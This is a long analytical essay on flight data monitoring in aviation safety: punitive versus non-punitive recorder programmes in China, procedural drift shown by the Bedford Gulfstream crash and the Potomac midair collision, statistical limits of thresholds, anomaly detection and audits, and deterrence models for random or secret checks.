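India continued to intervene after hard landings. Business Standard reports that the DGCA later faulted Akasa Air for only counselling a pilot after a hard landing in which the aircraft bounced. The rules required additional training, including simulator sessions. This training can address a lack of skill, but pilots may still dread it if they think it will harm their careers.

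### How recorder data became a disciplinary tool in China

In 1997 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) ordered airlines to install quick access recorders, which store flight data in a form that is easier to retrieve than a crash recorder's. It wanted to speed up incident investigations, and it left airlines to decide how to use the data from routine flights. Rosenkrans (2009) reports in *Fairly Disciplined* that many airlines used these data to discipline pilots, even for minor exceedances.

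Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China, said that pilots flew knowing the "QAR police" were looking over their shoulders. He believed this pressure damaged their judgement and made flights less safe.

Shanghai Airlines began its own programme in 2000, monitoring events such as hard landings, long landings and unstable approaches. When the software detected an event, a middle manager called in the pilots and punished them, and the airline named them in a notice to the whole fleet. Fan Hai-xiang, who directed the airline's flight training centre, recalled that crews said as little as possible to avoid making trouble for themselves or their colleagues. The information that safety staff did get was often two or three weeks old.

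The penalties also led captains to keep the landings for themselves, because the airline punished the captain for a first officer's mistake. This may reduce the risk of an exceedance that day, but the first officer loses practice and will eventually become a captain with less experience. It shifts risk much further into the future than a few seconds of floating does. Software that looks for hard landings would not detect this loss of experience, and might even show an improvement at first.

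### The reform at Shanghai Airlines

In 2003 the CAAC asked airlines to create non-punitive programmes. Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) notes that non-punitive flight data monitoring was to become an international standard for some commercial operators on 1 January 2005. Fan, who had visited such programmes in Western countries, proposed a compromise he described as "less punitive". At an ICAO seminar in 2004, foreign specialists questioned why he wanted to keep any discipline.

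Fan's senior managers would not give up punishment for the most serious events, but he persuaded them to limit it by arguing that middle managers would look for causes elsewhere once they could no longer single out a pilot. The airline tested the new policy in 2005 and adopted it fully in 2006.

For minor and moderate exceedances, a crew could avoid discipline on three conditions. They had to report the event within 48 hours, the recorded data had to confirm the report, and they must not have had a related exceedance in the previous 12 months. Rosenkrans gives the thresholds for hard landings and compares the new consequences with those at a typical Chinese airline:

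| Peak acceleration | Typical Chinese programme | Shanghai Airlines after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.1 g (normal) | No action | No action |
| 1.4 g or less (minor) | Counselling | Trend monitoring only, if the crew meets the three conditions |
| 1.6 g (moderate) | Possible fine, suspension and naming in a fleet notice | Counselling, with names withheld from middle managers if the crew reported in time |
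| 1.8 g (severe exceedance) | Same as for 1.6 g | Discipline, but no naming unless the event recurs or the crew failed to report in time |
| 2.0 g (severe hard landing) | Same as for 1.6 g | Suspension, retraining, naming and a possible fine, even if the crew reported |

The CAAC investigated any landing that exceeded 2.0 g or caused damage, so the consequences fell outside the airline's programme. Suspensions lasted 30 days, but pilots did not lose their jobs.

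The new policy removed much, but not all, of the incentive to float at lower readings. A pilot could still face discipline at 1.8 g, although the 737-800's maintenance manual sets the hard-landing threshold at 2.1 g. A crew could also lose its protection after a second moderate event within a year, so a pilot who had just had a first would have a particular reason to land softly.

Middle managers resisted the change. One, responsible for two 737 fleets, asked Fan who the pilot in an anonymous notice was. He said that if the pilot belonged to another manager's fleet, he would do nothing in his own. Fan refused because he wanted the manager to solve the problem in the fleet instead of finding a person to blame. According to Fan, most pilots welcomed the trial, and many had always thought it fair to punish big mistakes but objected to punishment for small ones. Pilot representatives also helped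 decide what counted as an exceedance.

### What one airline's results can show

Crews at Shanghai Airlines filed 4 event reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. The increase is too large to be chance and began when the airline changed its policy, which is strong evidence that the old system had discouraged reporting. Fan also said that captains had become comfortable letting first officers fly, but he gave no figures.

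Pilots had good reason to report any landing that might have been too firm, because the recorder would probably reveal an exceedance anyway and prompt reporting now reduced the punishment. Many of the reports concerned suspected events that were not exceedances. A secure website may also have made reporting easier. The increase in reports therefore does not necessarily mean that pilots had become more open in general. Still, the airline was now hearing from crews within two days and could learn things from them that were missing from the recorded data.

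Fan said the exceedance rate "did not go up" as reports increased. This is relevant to the main argument for punishment, that pilots will become careless without it. The software detected exceedances whether or not crews reported them, so the rate should not have depended on their willingness to report. But the article does not give the rate, and the airline had adjusted its event definitions between 2000 and 2004. If it adjusted them again, the rates before and after the reform may not be comparable.

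A before-and-after account from one airline also cannot separate the policy's effects from those of other changes, such as changes in training, routes and aircraft. Rosenkrans gives no touchdown distances, so the account cannot show whether pilots landed longer under the old system or stopped doing so under the new one. Long landings made up 13% of the reports from 2005 to 2007, but this reflects what crews chose to report.

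The airline could have tested this with data it already had. Suppose its average touchdown point moved from 2,000 feet to 1,800 after the reform, while the average at a similar airline that kept its penalties moved from 2,000 feet to 1,950. If both used the same runways and aircraft types, the reform would account for about 150 feet of the change, assuming nothing else had affected only one of them. The airlines could also check whether landings bunched just below each acceleration limit, and compare how often captains let first officers land.

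### Current rules and research in China

Under the 2024 text of the airline operating rules issued by China's Ministry of Transport (交通运输部), airlines may use data from flight recorders and quick access recorders only for accident and incident investigations and in a few other cases, such as maintenance, the airline's flight data analysis programme, and when the data is de-identified. Any such use must also comply with ICAO's standards for protecting safety data. The article that sets these limits does not mention fines or suspensions, so the protection for pilots depends largely on how airlines and regulators apply those standards. The regulator may also examine the raw data whenever it considers this necessary.

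Researchers are still developing ways to rate individual pilots from the same data. Wang, Wei and Zou (2024) write in *Classification and management method of errors and violations in civil aviation* that most Chinese airlines assess pilots' technique by whether they trigger exceedances. The paper proposes separate scores for errors, which call for training, and violations, which call for work on attitudes.

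To classify the events, they asked 76 instructors, captains and first officers to imagine a pilot who had triggered the same event several times in a year, with faulty equipment and the environment ruled out as causes. The respondents rated the likely cause from 1 (entirely a lack of skill) to 5 (entirely bad habits or attitude). The published results imply average ratings of 1.9 for high landing loads and 2.0 for touching down too early or too late, compared with 4.2 for taking off without clearance. Pilots have an interest in blaming hard landings on a lack of skill, but if they are right, even repeated hard landings mainly call for training. A fine would not teach pilots to flare at the right height, and it could easily lead them to float past the touchdown point to avoid a hard landing.

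It is unclear how far Chinese airlines have abandoned such penalties. In 2009 a CAAC official acknowledged that some still used the data mainly to punish pilots, and said that new guidance would forbid this. The regulator issued guidance in 2012 and revised it in 2015, but the forum post about demerit points and docked pay dates from 2017. If the post was accurate, some airlines were still punishing pilots 14 years after the regulator first asked for non-punitive programmes.

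## Drift that recorded parameters do not show

When a pilot floats along the runway to avoid a hard landing, an analyst can still work out from the recorded data where the aircraft touched down. Other departures from procedure can continue for years without changing any figure that an airline or regulator watches. Some leave no trace in the recording, some leave a trace that nobody examines, and some fall outside the definition of a reportable event. A whole fleet can also change its habits together, which changes the "normal" flight that analysts compare each new one against.

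### Checks that leave no trace

If the switches end up in the same positions, the recorded data are the same whether the captain reads the checklist carefully, rushes it or recites it from memory. The difference matters when the captain forgets a switch. Suppose that crews who work from memory miss a particular item on one flight in 1,000, and crews who read the checklist miss it on one in 10,000. If every crew in a fleet that makes 200 flights a day changed from reading to reciting, the item would be missed about once every five days instead of once every 50. An analyst might eventually notice this if the missed item leaves a trace and the software checks for it. On the other 999 flights in 1,000, the data would not show that the crews had changed how they work.

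A Gulfstream G-IV business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2014. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, cites a pilot who had flown with the captain and said the captain had memorised the checklists and did not normally ask for a formal reading. On the accident flight, the cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of any of the five checklists due before takeoff. Flight data monitoring does not normally include cockpit conversations, so it would not have shown this.

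Another of the crew's checks required only that they notice the control yoke moving. As a G-IV accelerates from 60 to 80 knots, the air pushes the yoke from fully forward to its neutral position. If this has not happened by 80 knots, something is blocking the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose), and the pilots should abandon the takeoff. On all of the aircraft's previous 175 takeoffs, the elevators began to move at the expected speed. But the air moves them whether or not anyone is watching, so the recordings cannot show whether the crew ever made the check. On the accident takeoff the elevators did not move, and apparently neither pilot noticed.

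### The control checks at Bedford

Pilots of the G-IV must also move the flight controls through their full travel after starting the engines. The recorder stores the movement of the control surfaces, so this check does appear in the data.

On the evening of 31 May 2014, the crew did not release the aircraft's gust lock when they started the engines. The lock protects the control surfaces from wind by holding them still while the aircraft is parked. The crew then skipped the control check, which would have shown that the lock was on.

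A mechanical interlock should have prevented the pilots from advancing the throttles far enough to take off with the lock on, but it did not work as intended. On nine other G-IVs investigators tested, the throttles moved three to four times as far as the designers had meant to allow. The captain felt the restriction at Bedford but engaged the automatic throttle and continued. When he tried to raise the nose, he found the controls locked and said so. The crew could still have stopped on the pavement by rejecting the takeoff within about 11 seconds of that remark. They began braking about 10 seconds after it and reduced power four seconds later. The aircraft ran into a ravine and burned, and all seven people on board died.

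Investigators then found from the aircraft's quick access recorder that the pilots had not performed a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. Their operator had no flight data monitoring programme, and nobody had looked for the omission before the pilots died.

The company's other safeguards were no better at detecting the habit. The chief pilot was responsible for making sure that pilots followed procedures, but he was one of the two pilots. The company passed a safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not observe a flight and accepted annual simulator checks as evidence that the captain used checklists properly. The NTSB thought that even an observer in the cockpit might not have discovered how often the crew departed from procedure. The recorder provided better evidence because it had captured months of flights on which no examiner was watching the pilots.

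The two pilots had flown almost exclusively with each other for several years, which probably made the habit easier to form. Pilots at a large airline often fly with someone they have just met, so a captain who skips a check will eventually fly with a first officer who expects it to be done. A pair who always fly together can drop a check without anyone objecting. The NTSB suggested that small operators might therefore face a much greater risk of drift, and that this crew might not have been unusual.

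### How common were skipped checks?

The NTSB could find no data on how often business crews performed the control check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out from existing flight data. NBAA reported its findings in *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016).

The researchers analysed 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015. According to NBAA, they counted a check as valid only if the pilots moved every control specified in the aircraft's manual from stop to stop. Crews made only a partial check before 15% of the flights and no valid check before another 2%. Flight Safety Foundation puts overall noncompliance at 17.66%, or about 25,400 flights.

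The 2% is the more worrying figure for an accident like Bedford. A pilot who moved the controls only halfway would probably still have discovered that the gust lock was on, because the lock restricts all the main controls. A partial check is less useful for finding an obstruction near the end of the controls' travel. However, the NTSB's 98% is the share of flights without a complete check, so the comparable figure for the wider fleet is 17.66%. By that measure, the Bedford crew was far worse than average, but many other crews also failed to complete the check.

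The true rate across business aviation may be higher. The NTSB had told the association to work with existing flight data groups, which business operators of this kind join voluntarily. Those that join are probably more careful than those that don't. The Bedford operator, for example, would not have been in the sample.

An average also does not show how the omissions are distributed. A rate of 2% could mean that every crew forgets the check on one flight in 50, or that two crews in every 100 never do it. A reminder to all pilots might solve the first problem. Solving the second requires identifying those crews, which is impossible in a survey of anonymous flights. An operator's gatekeeper could identify them by calculating a separate rate for each crew.

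According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the rate of noncompliance fell after the accident. Gulfstream wrote to its operators twice that summer to remind them about the check, and news of the crash probably had an effect as well. But the survey begins in January 2013, so about 17 months of its data predate the crash. The NTSB described the analysis as relatively simple, and someone could have measured the problem earlier if they had thought to ask whether pilots were performing such a basic check.

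### Which close encounters counted near Washington

On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was on a published river route with a 200-foot altitude limit. A helicopter at that limit over the east bank would have been only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to the runway.

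The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compares what different monitoring systems recorded in the years before the collision. The records cover different periods, and some systems probably contain the same events.

| Record | Period | Events near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 |
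| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 |
| Encounters of all kinds that FAA software selected as potentially risky | June 2022 – May 2025 | 874 |
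| Of those 874, the number FAA reviewers classed as near midair collisions | June 2022 – May 2025 | 0 |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not close to becoming collisions, since an encounter could involve two aircraft nearly a mile apart and flying away from each other. But controllers normally had to keep an airliner and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, and every one of these pairs was closer than both limits.

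The encounters could still be legal because of visual separation. A controller tells a helicopter pilot about an approaching airliner. The pilot reports seeing it and asks for visual separation, and the controller approves. The pilot is then responsible for avoiding the airliner, and no minimum distance applies, so a helicopter could pass 300 feet below an airliner without breaking any separation standard. A former manager at the tower said that controllers there relied on this method "99% of the time" because the helicopter routes were so close to the approach paths.

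Radar data do not record whether visual separation was in use, so an analyst cannot tell from distance alone whether anyone broke a rule. This makes it hard to use violations as a measure of risk. If controllers use visual separation more often, fewer close encounters count as violations, even if the aircraft are just as close as before.

The FAA had software that calculated a risk index for each pair of aircraft from their distance, predicted closest approach and closing speed, without reference to the rules, and sent the worst cases to human reviewers. But the NTSB found that the reviewers' judgements were subjective and mostly concerned compliance with regulations. The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. A reviewer who believed that a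 helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight could easily decide that no collision had been possible.

At Dallas–Fort Worth, managers had to misclassify events to keep them out of the error count, but reviewers of the Washington data could have followed the rules honestly and still counted almost no errors.

Another FAA system held records of 348 encounters from January 2018 to February 2025 in which an airplane came within 500 feet of a helicopter on one of two river routes. The FAA used that system mainly to study air traffic efficiency. It had not tracked these encounters or used the system to check helicopters' altitudes. On the stretch of river where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights between January 2024 and January 2025 were above the altitude limit at least once.

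### Why the airport's alert rate looked good

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which has two levels of alert. A traffic advisory is a warning about a nearby aircraft, and a resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend. To reduce false alarms, TCAS suppresses resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The crew of Flight 5342 received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory.

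Resolution advisories were also the best-monitored alerts. PSA required its pilots to report them, but not traffic advisories. Nearly every airliner recorded resolution advisories for flight data monitoring, but about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to save traffic advisories.

Washington had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights between February 2020 and February 2025, compared with 21.7 nationwide, so it seemed safer than average by this measure. The 900-foot cutoff applies at every airport and does not by itself explain the low rate, but it hides more encounters at an airport where helicopters pass under the final approach at 200 feet. From 2021 to 2024, airlines' recorded data contained 5,328 traffic advisories caused by helicopters near the airport and only 78 resolution advisories.

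PSA had a flight data programme, reviewed its pilots' reports and compared itself with other airlines, but did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. It had no access to the FAA's radar-based data on close encounters. FAA officials acknowledged after the accident that they had missed the signs.

The NTSB found evidence that tower staff, without needing these statistics, had identified a hotspot where the collision later happened and had proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but that the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted them.

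### What "traffic in sight" concealed

The use of visual separation had also drifted in a way that radar analysis could not have revealed. Pilots are supposed to request it only after they have seen the other aircraft. An experienced Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes asked earlier, when he knew roughly where the airliner was and expected to see it within 15 to 20 seconds. He did this because the controller might otherwise have made him wait. He had never taught anyone to do it, but he assumed that other pilots did it too.

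The pilots say the same words whether or not they can see the airliner, so a controller who hears them may wrongly conclude that the crew needs no more help. The instructor on the helicopter that crashed replied so quickly to the first warning about the airliner that the NTSB thought he had probably developed the same habit. He died in the collision, so nobody can confirm this.

The NTSB calls this normalization of deviance. Asking early kept the traffic moving and usually did no harm, because the airliner was where the pilot expected it to be. Controllers had similar habits. Two months before the accident, FAA evaluators heard a controller tell airline crews that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had said so. The evaluators noted a few such cases, but the FAA did not treat them as signs of a wider problem.

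### Would a broader definition have worked?

A system that counted every close encounter would have recorded too many to investigate individually, about 390 a month at this airport alone. Controllers already had a similar problem with the alarm that warns of conflicts on their screens. Research cited by the NTSB estimates that 81–87% of these alarms are nuisances, and controllers who hear false alarms all day may respond poorly to a serious alarm.

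But a monitoring programme can count events without investigating them all. It could plot all 15,214 on a map and investigate only the 85 in which the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Those amount to about two a month, or one in every 11,100 airline operations. All 85 involved airplanes arriving at the airport. After the accident, the FAA mapped encounters using its other radar system and found a concentration at the accident site.

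Choosing the right map is easier after a collision. Before the collision, analysts would have needed figures from other airports to judge whether 85 was unusual, but the FAA had no standard definition of "too close" for producing those figures. The NTSB therefore recommended an objective definition based on proximity and a public database of the encounters that meet it.

The FAA has since used such data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes elsewhere. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB*, an article for the aviation news site AVweb, that the FAA has also issued a directive intended to keep airplanes and helicopters apart, but that the NTSB considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable.

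A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* that the committee found the FAA had not consistently used the safety information it had to identify new hazards or check whether its remedies worked. Some of the hazards remain, according to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*.

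### When the reference moves with the fleet

Even a well-chosen event can stop detecting drift if an airline keeps adjusting its definition. In an invented example, an airline's touchdown accelerations are normally distributed with a mean of 1.20 g and a standard deviation of 0.10 g. The airline flags landings above 1.40 g, two standard deviations above the mean, so its event rate is 2.3%.

Over several years, crews start to land more firmly and the mean rises to 1.25 g. The fixed limit is now only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags 6.7% of landings and the airline can see that something has changed. Now suppose the airline instead resets its limit every year to two standard deviations above the latest mean:

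| Mean acceleration | Landings above a fixed limit of 1.40 g | Limit after a reset | Landings above the reset limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 g | 2.3% | 1.40 g | 2.3% |
| 1.25 g | 6.7% | 1.45 g | 2.3% |
| 1.30 g | 15.9% | 1.50 g | 2.3% |

The last column never changes because, for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of landings above the limit is:

P(X > μ + 2σ) = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 2.3%

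Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The mean cancels out, so the event rate does not depend on how firmly the average crew lands. A landing at 1.44 g would have triggered an event in the first year, but not after the mean reached 1.25 g. An airline that always examines its firmest 2% of landings has the same problem, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Airlines can have good reasons to reset a limit. A new aircraft type may have stiffer landing gear, or the airline may replace its sensors. In those cases, a fixed limit could produce a rise in events with no change in how pilots fly. The airline can avoid losing the trend by recording changes to the limit, such as a rise from 1.40 to 1.50 g, alongside the event rate. It could also plot the mean landing acceleration. With 73,000 landings a year, an increase of 0.01 g from one year to the next would be about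 19 times the standard error, too large for random variation to plausibly explain.

Comparing an airline with its competitors can fail in the same way. The comparison will reveal a change at one airline, but if crews at every airline start landing more firmly for the same reason, such as pressure to leave the runway sooner, each airline will remain close to the average.

### What anomaly detection adds

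Exceedance software finds only events that somebody has defined. Anomaly detection software looks for flights that differ from the rest, without a separate threshold for each parameter. It describes each flight by a long list of numbers, such as the speed, height, descent rate and flap position at many points along the approach. It learns which combinations are common and flags the flights furthest from them.

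This can reveal a problem even when every value is within its own limit. On a normal descent path, a faster aircraft also has to descend faster, so groundspeed and descent rate rise and fall together. Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which a flight's groundspeed and descent rate differ from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. One common measure of how unusual the combination is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is:

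D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation between groundspeed and descent rate is 0.8. A flight that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 2.5. If the values are normally distributed, about 29% of flights would be at least that unusual. A flight that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in groundspeed but 1.5 below in descent rate has a D² of 22.5, which only about one flight in 77,000 would reach. It is descending too slowly for its speed, so it is probably moving above the proper path. A limit of two standard deviations on each measure would flag neither flight.

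Some more elaborate methods group similar flights into clusters. Others train a neural network to compress and reconstruct each flight's data, then flag the flights it reconstructs badly. Both can handle many more parameters and more complicated patterns. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* argues that advanced analytics in general could help identify workforce-related hazards before they affect traditional safety indicators.

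An analyst still has to decide what each anomaly means. Some, like the sidestep to a parallel runway, will be legitimate. If the software flags the most unusual 1% of 73,000 flights a year, it will flag 730 flights however safe the airline is.

Anomaly detection is much less suitable for a departure from procedure that most crews share, because it learns what is normal from those same crews. Take a single yes-or-no measurement, such as whether the crew performed a complete control check, and let q be the share of flights on which crews omit it. A flight without the check then differs from the average by this many standard deviations:

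√((1 − q) / q)

| Share of flights without a complete check | Distance of a flight without the check | Distance of a flight with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0 | 0.14 |
| 17.66% (the NBAA survey) | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 98% (the Bedford crew) | 0.14 | 7.0 |

Software that flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average will stop flagging omissions once they occur on more than 10% of flights. If it had been trained only on the Bedford crew's own takeoffs, it would have flagged the three or four on which the pilots did the check properly. Algorithms that use other formulas will also stop flagging a habit once it becomes common enough, if they treat common behaviour as normal.

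A larger comparison group would help detect a crew like Bedford's. In the NBAA sample, more than four in five flights had a complete check, so a crew that almost always omitted it should have stood out, at least if the software considered its flights together. A larger group would not help if most of the industry had stopped doing the check.

Analysts can also compare current flights with a stored sample from years ago, which would reveal gradual drift if it began after the sample was taken. The surest comparison is with the written procedure. The NBAA researchers counted the flights that did not follow the manufacturer's instructions, so their method would have worked just as well if every crew had been skipping the check. But someone first has to choose which instruction to test, and the required action has to leave a trace.

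### What a clean sample can rule out

Actions that leave no trace still require a human observer, and observers see only a small share of flights. Suppose observers ride on 300 randomly chosen flights and never see a crew recite a checklist from memory. The airline might conclude that its crews always read the checklist. But if the true rate of reciting were p, the probability of seeing no cases in 300 independent flights would be:

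(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The probability of a clean result is 5% when the true rate, p, is about 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. In a fleet that makes 219,000 flights in three years, that could be nearly 2,200 flights. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of observations. With the 50 observations per fleet that the FAA recommends as a minimum for LOSA, the limit is almost 6%, or about 12,700 flights.

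Detecting rare omissions would require impractically large audits. An airline would need about 30,000 observations without a single case to establish, with the same confidence, that crews recite the checklist on fewer than one flight in 10,000. That is more observations than The LOSA Collaborative's archive held at the end of 2018.

The observer effect raises these limits further. If crews suppress half of their deviations in front of an observer, 300 clean flights are compatible with a rate of about 2% on unobserved flights. The share they suppress could be higher for a habit as easy to suppress as reciting a checklist.

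The number of different crews the observers see also matters. Suppose 3% of crews always recite the checklist and the rest never do. If observers fly once with each of 300 randomly chosen crews, the chance of missing the habit is about 0.01%. If they fly ten times with each of 30 crews, also 300 flights in total, the chance is 40%.

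## Random checks, undisclosed thresholds and combined data sources

An airline worried about what its monitoring misses could observe more flights, keep its thresholds secret, install cameras or punish the crews it catches. Which of these helps depends on whether the airline wants to deter departures from procedure or learn how crews normally fly. Deterrence requires crews to expect consequences, but that expectation makes them less likely to fly as they would if nobody were watching.

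### When a penalty deters

Economists describe deterrence with a simple inspection model. Let g be what a crew gains from a deviation, p the chance that someone detects it, and F the penalty. The crew has a reason to comply when:

p × F > g

Suppose a crew saves effort worth $10 to them by reciting a checklist from memory, and the airline fines crews $2,000 when it catches them. To deter this, the airline must detect more than 0.5% of cases. In a fleet that makes 73,000 flights a year, it would have to check more than 365 flights a year, or about one a day, even if every check caught the habit. With only 50 observations in three years, the chance of detection would be about 1 in 4,400, and the fine would have to exceed $43,000.

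This assumes that crews don't know which flights the airline is checking. An observer in the cockpit removes that uncertainty. The chance of detection is close to 100% on the observed flight and zero on the others, so a large fine could lead crews to complete checklists perfectly when observed without changing what they do on other flights.

A flight recorder runs on every flight, so p is close to 1 for any event the software is set to detect. Even a small penalty, such as an embarrassing talk with a manager, can then outweigh the gain. But the penalty may not produce the behaviour the airline wants, since a pilot can avoid a hard-landing event by floating along the runway.

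The model applies only to deliberate choices, because a fine cannot deter a slip or a habit that nobody at the airline recognises as a departure from procedure. Penalties also discourage reporting. After Shanghai Airlines softened its rules, its crews began to file hundreds of reports.

### Announcing what is monitored

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the example of traffic police to examine whether schools should announce what an exam will cover. If there are too few police to cover every road and drivers know where the police are, they slow down on those roads and speed everywhere else. If the locations are secret, drivers face a small chance of a fine on every road. Secrecy is better when that chance is enough to deter them, because nobody speeds. Otherwise everybody speeds everywhere, and announcing the locations would at least make a few roads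 safe.

The same reasoning applies to an airline that requires ten spoken checks on every flight but has time to verify only two from a recording. Skipping a check is worth $10 to the crew. If the airline announces which two it will verify, the crew faces the full penalty for skipping those and none for skipping the others. If it picks two at random and keeps them secret, the expected penalty for skipping any one check is one fifth of the full amount.

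| Penalty for a missed check | Checks performed if the airline announces the two | Checks performed if it keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | 2 | 0 |
| $100 | 2 | 10 |

Keeping the checks secret works better once the penalty exceeds $50. In general, if the airline verifies k of n equally important checks, F is the penalty and g is the gain from skipping a check, secrecy works better when (k/n)F > g, and announcing the checks works better when (k/n)F < g < F.

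Lazear concluded that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the exam will cover. Those pupils would give up if they had to prepare for everything, much as the crews in the table perform no checks when the penalty is $30 and the airline keeps its choice secret. Pupils who learn easily may study the whole syllabus if they don't know which part will be tested.

The table shows a sharp switch because it assumes every crew has the same gain, but real crews differ. If their gains were spread evenly between zero and $100, a penalty of $50 would produce an average of one check per flight under either policy. The 10% of crews whose gain is below $10 would perform all ten checks under secrecy, and the 50% whose gain is below $50 would perform two with an announcement. The better policy therefore depends on how many crews are already close to complying, which an airline may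 not know.

If missing the altitude cross-check is far more dangerous than missing the other nine checks, the airline should probably announce that it always verifies that one. Announcements can also give pilots useful information, as the exceedance reports to the FAA's Learjet pilots did.

An airline that wants to estimate how often crews skip checks has a stronger reason for secrecy. Crews who know which two checks it will verify may perform those two and skip the rest. The airline would then record full compliance even if crews had performed only 20% of the checks.

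### Random timing and crackdowns

Random timing prevents people from preparing for a check, as counties near the pollution limit seem to have done when they knew the sampling dates. It also gives the airline a fairer sample than letting observers choose convenient flights, which could include too many daytime flights on easy routes. But it doesn't reduce the observer effect once an observer is in the cockpit and has asked the crew for permission to stay.

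Random audits of recordings avoid this problem, because an auditor can choose the flight after the crew has flown it. India TV's *DGCA announces stringent safety measures for non-scheduled operators* (2026) reports that India's aviation regulator plans more random audits of cockpit voice recordings at non-scheduled operators after a surge in accidents. Operators that fail to meet its standards could face penalties and lose their licences, and the regulator will hold senior managers personally responsible for systemic failures.

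In the inspection model, these audits should deter more deviations than the same number of observer visits, because crews know that any flight could be audited. But they may encourage crews to tailor what they say to the recorder. A pilot can say "checked" without looking at the instrument, or avoid discussing a mistake that a colleague could have learned from.

An airline may have too few auditors for evenly spread random checks to deter anyone. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best in this situation with intermittent periods of unusually heavy surveillance. For example, if an airline can audit 5% of its flights and the penalty for a deviation is $100, evenly spread audits create an expected penalty of $5. That is too little to deter a crew that gains $10 by deviating. If the airline instead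 concentrates the audits on a randomly chosen 40% of days and announces each one that morning, it can audit 12.5% of the flights on those days. This raises the expected penalty to $12.50, so crews comply on 40% of flights instead of none.

The crackdown would make the airline's data less representative. All the audits would come from days when crews were on their best behaviour, so an analyst who averaged the results would find no deviations.

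### Thresholds that pilots do not know

An airline could hide its event limits, or change them at random, so that pilots cannot aim just inside them. If the limit for speed at 1,000 feet were 12, 15 or 18 knots above target, each for a third of the year, a pilot who always flew 14 knots too fast would trigger events for a third of the year. Under a fixed limit of 15 knots, the same pilot would never trigger one. To be sure of avoiding events, pilots would have to fly closer to the target.

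Thresholds are hard to keep secret at an airline because pilots tell each other which flights led to a call. Secrecy may also damage trust. The pilots' association normally helps run the monitoring programme, so the airline would have to hide the thresholds from the association or ask it to hide them from its own members. Some thresholds must be disclosed because crews have to act on them, such as the criteria for abandoning an unstable approach.

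A workable compromise is to publish the target and the operating limit, but not the threshold at which the software logs an event. Changing that threshold would make the event rate jump from month to month, the same problem that moving reference values create. The airline can avoid this by saving the speed from every flight, calculating its trend with a fixed threshold, and using the changing threshold only to choose which flights to review.

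### Whole distributions and paired indicators

Saving a value from every flight also makes thresholds less important. A pilot who slows from 16 knots above target to 15 removes an event from the count but moves the average of 1,000 flights by only 0.001 knots. An analyst who plots the distribution may also see flights bunched near the threshold. The FAA considers data combined from many flights more valuable than a detailed record of one flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. It suggests, for example, comparing the average maximum descent rate below 2,000 feet by airport and aircraft type, which could show whether a high rate comes from the approach at one airport or from one fleet.

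Distributions take more skill to interpret than event counts, and they don't provide a threshold for action. If an airline rewarded managers for lowering average landing acceleration, that average would also become a target, and managers could lower it by encouraging every pilot to float a little, with no bunching to reveal it.

For this reason, an airline should pair touchdown force with touchdown distance. In an invented example, a fleet's average peak acceleration falls from 1.30 g to 1.24 g after a campaign against firm landings:

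| | Average peak acceleration | Average touchdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 1.30 g | 1,600 feet |
| After, if pilots flare better | 1.24 g | 1,600 feet |
| After, if pilots float | 1.24 g | 2,050 feet |

The acceleration figure alone is not enough to distinguish the two outcomes. The airline should compare the averages or, better, plot force against distance for every landing. It could miss the change if it counted only the long landings.

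A good second indicator measures what people are most likely to sacrifice to improve the first. Emergency departments could pair waiting times with the number of patients they admit and then send home without a procedure. But someone has to foresee the sacrifice. Force and distance would both look excellent at an airline where captains had stopped letting first officers land, so the airline would also need to track the share of landings by first officers. Each extra indicator requires more analysis and gives pilots another number to think about.

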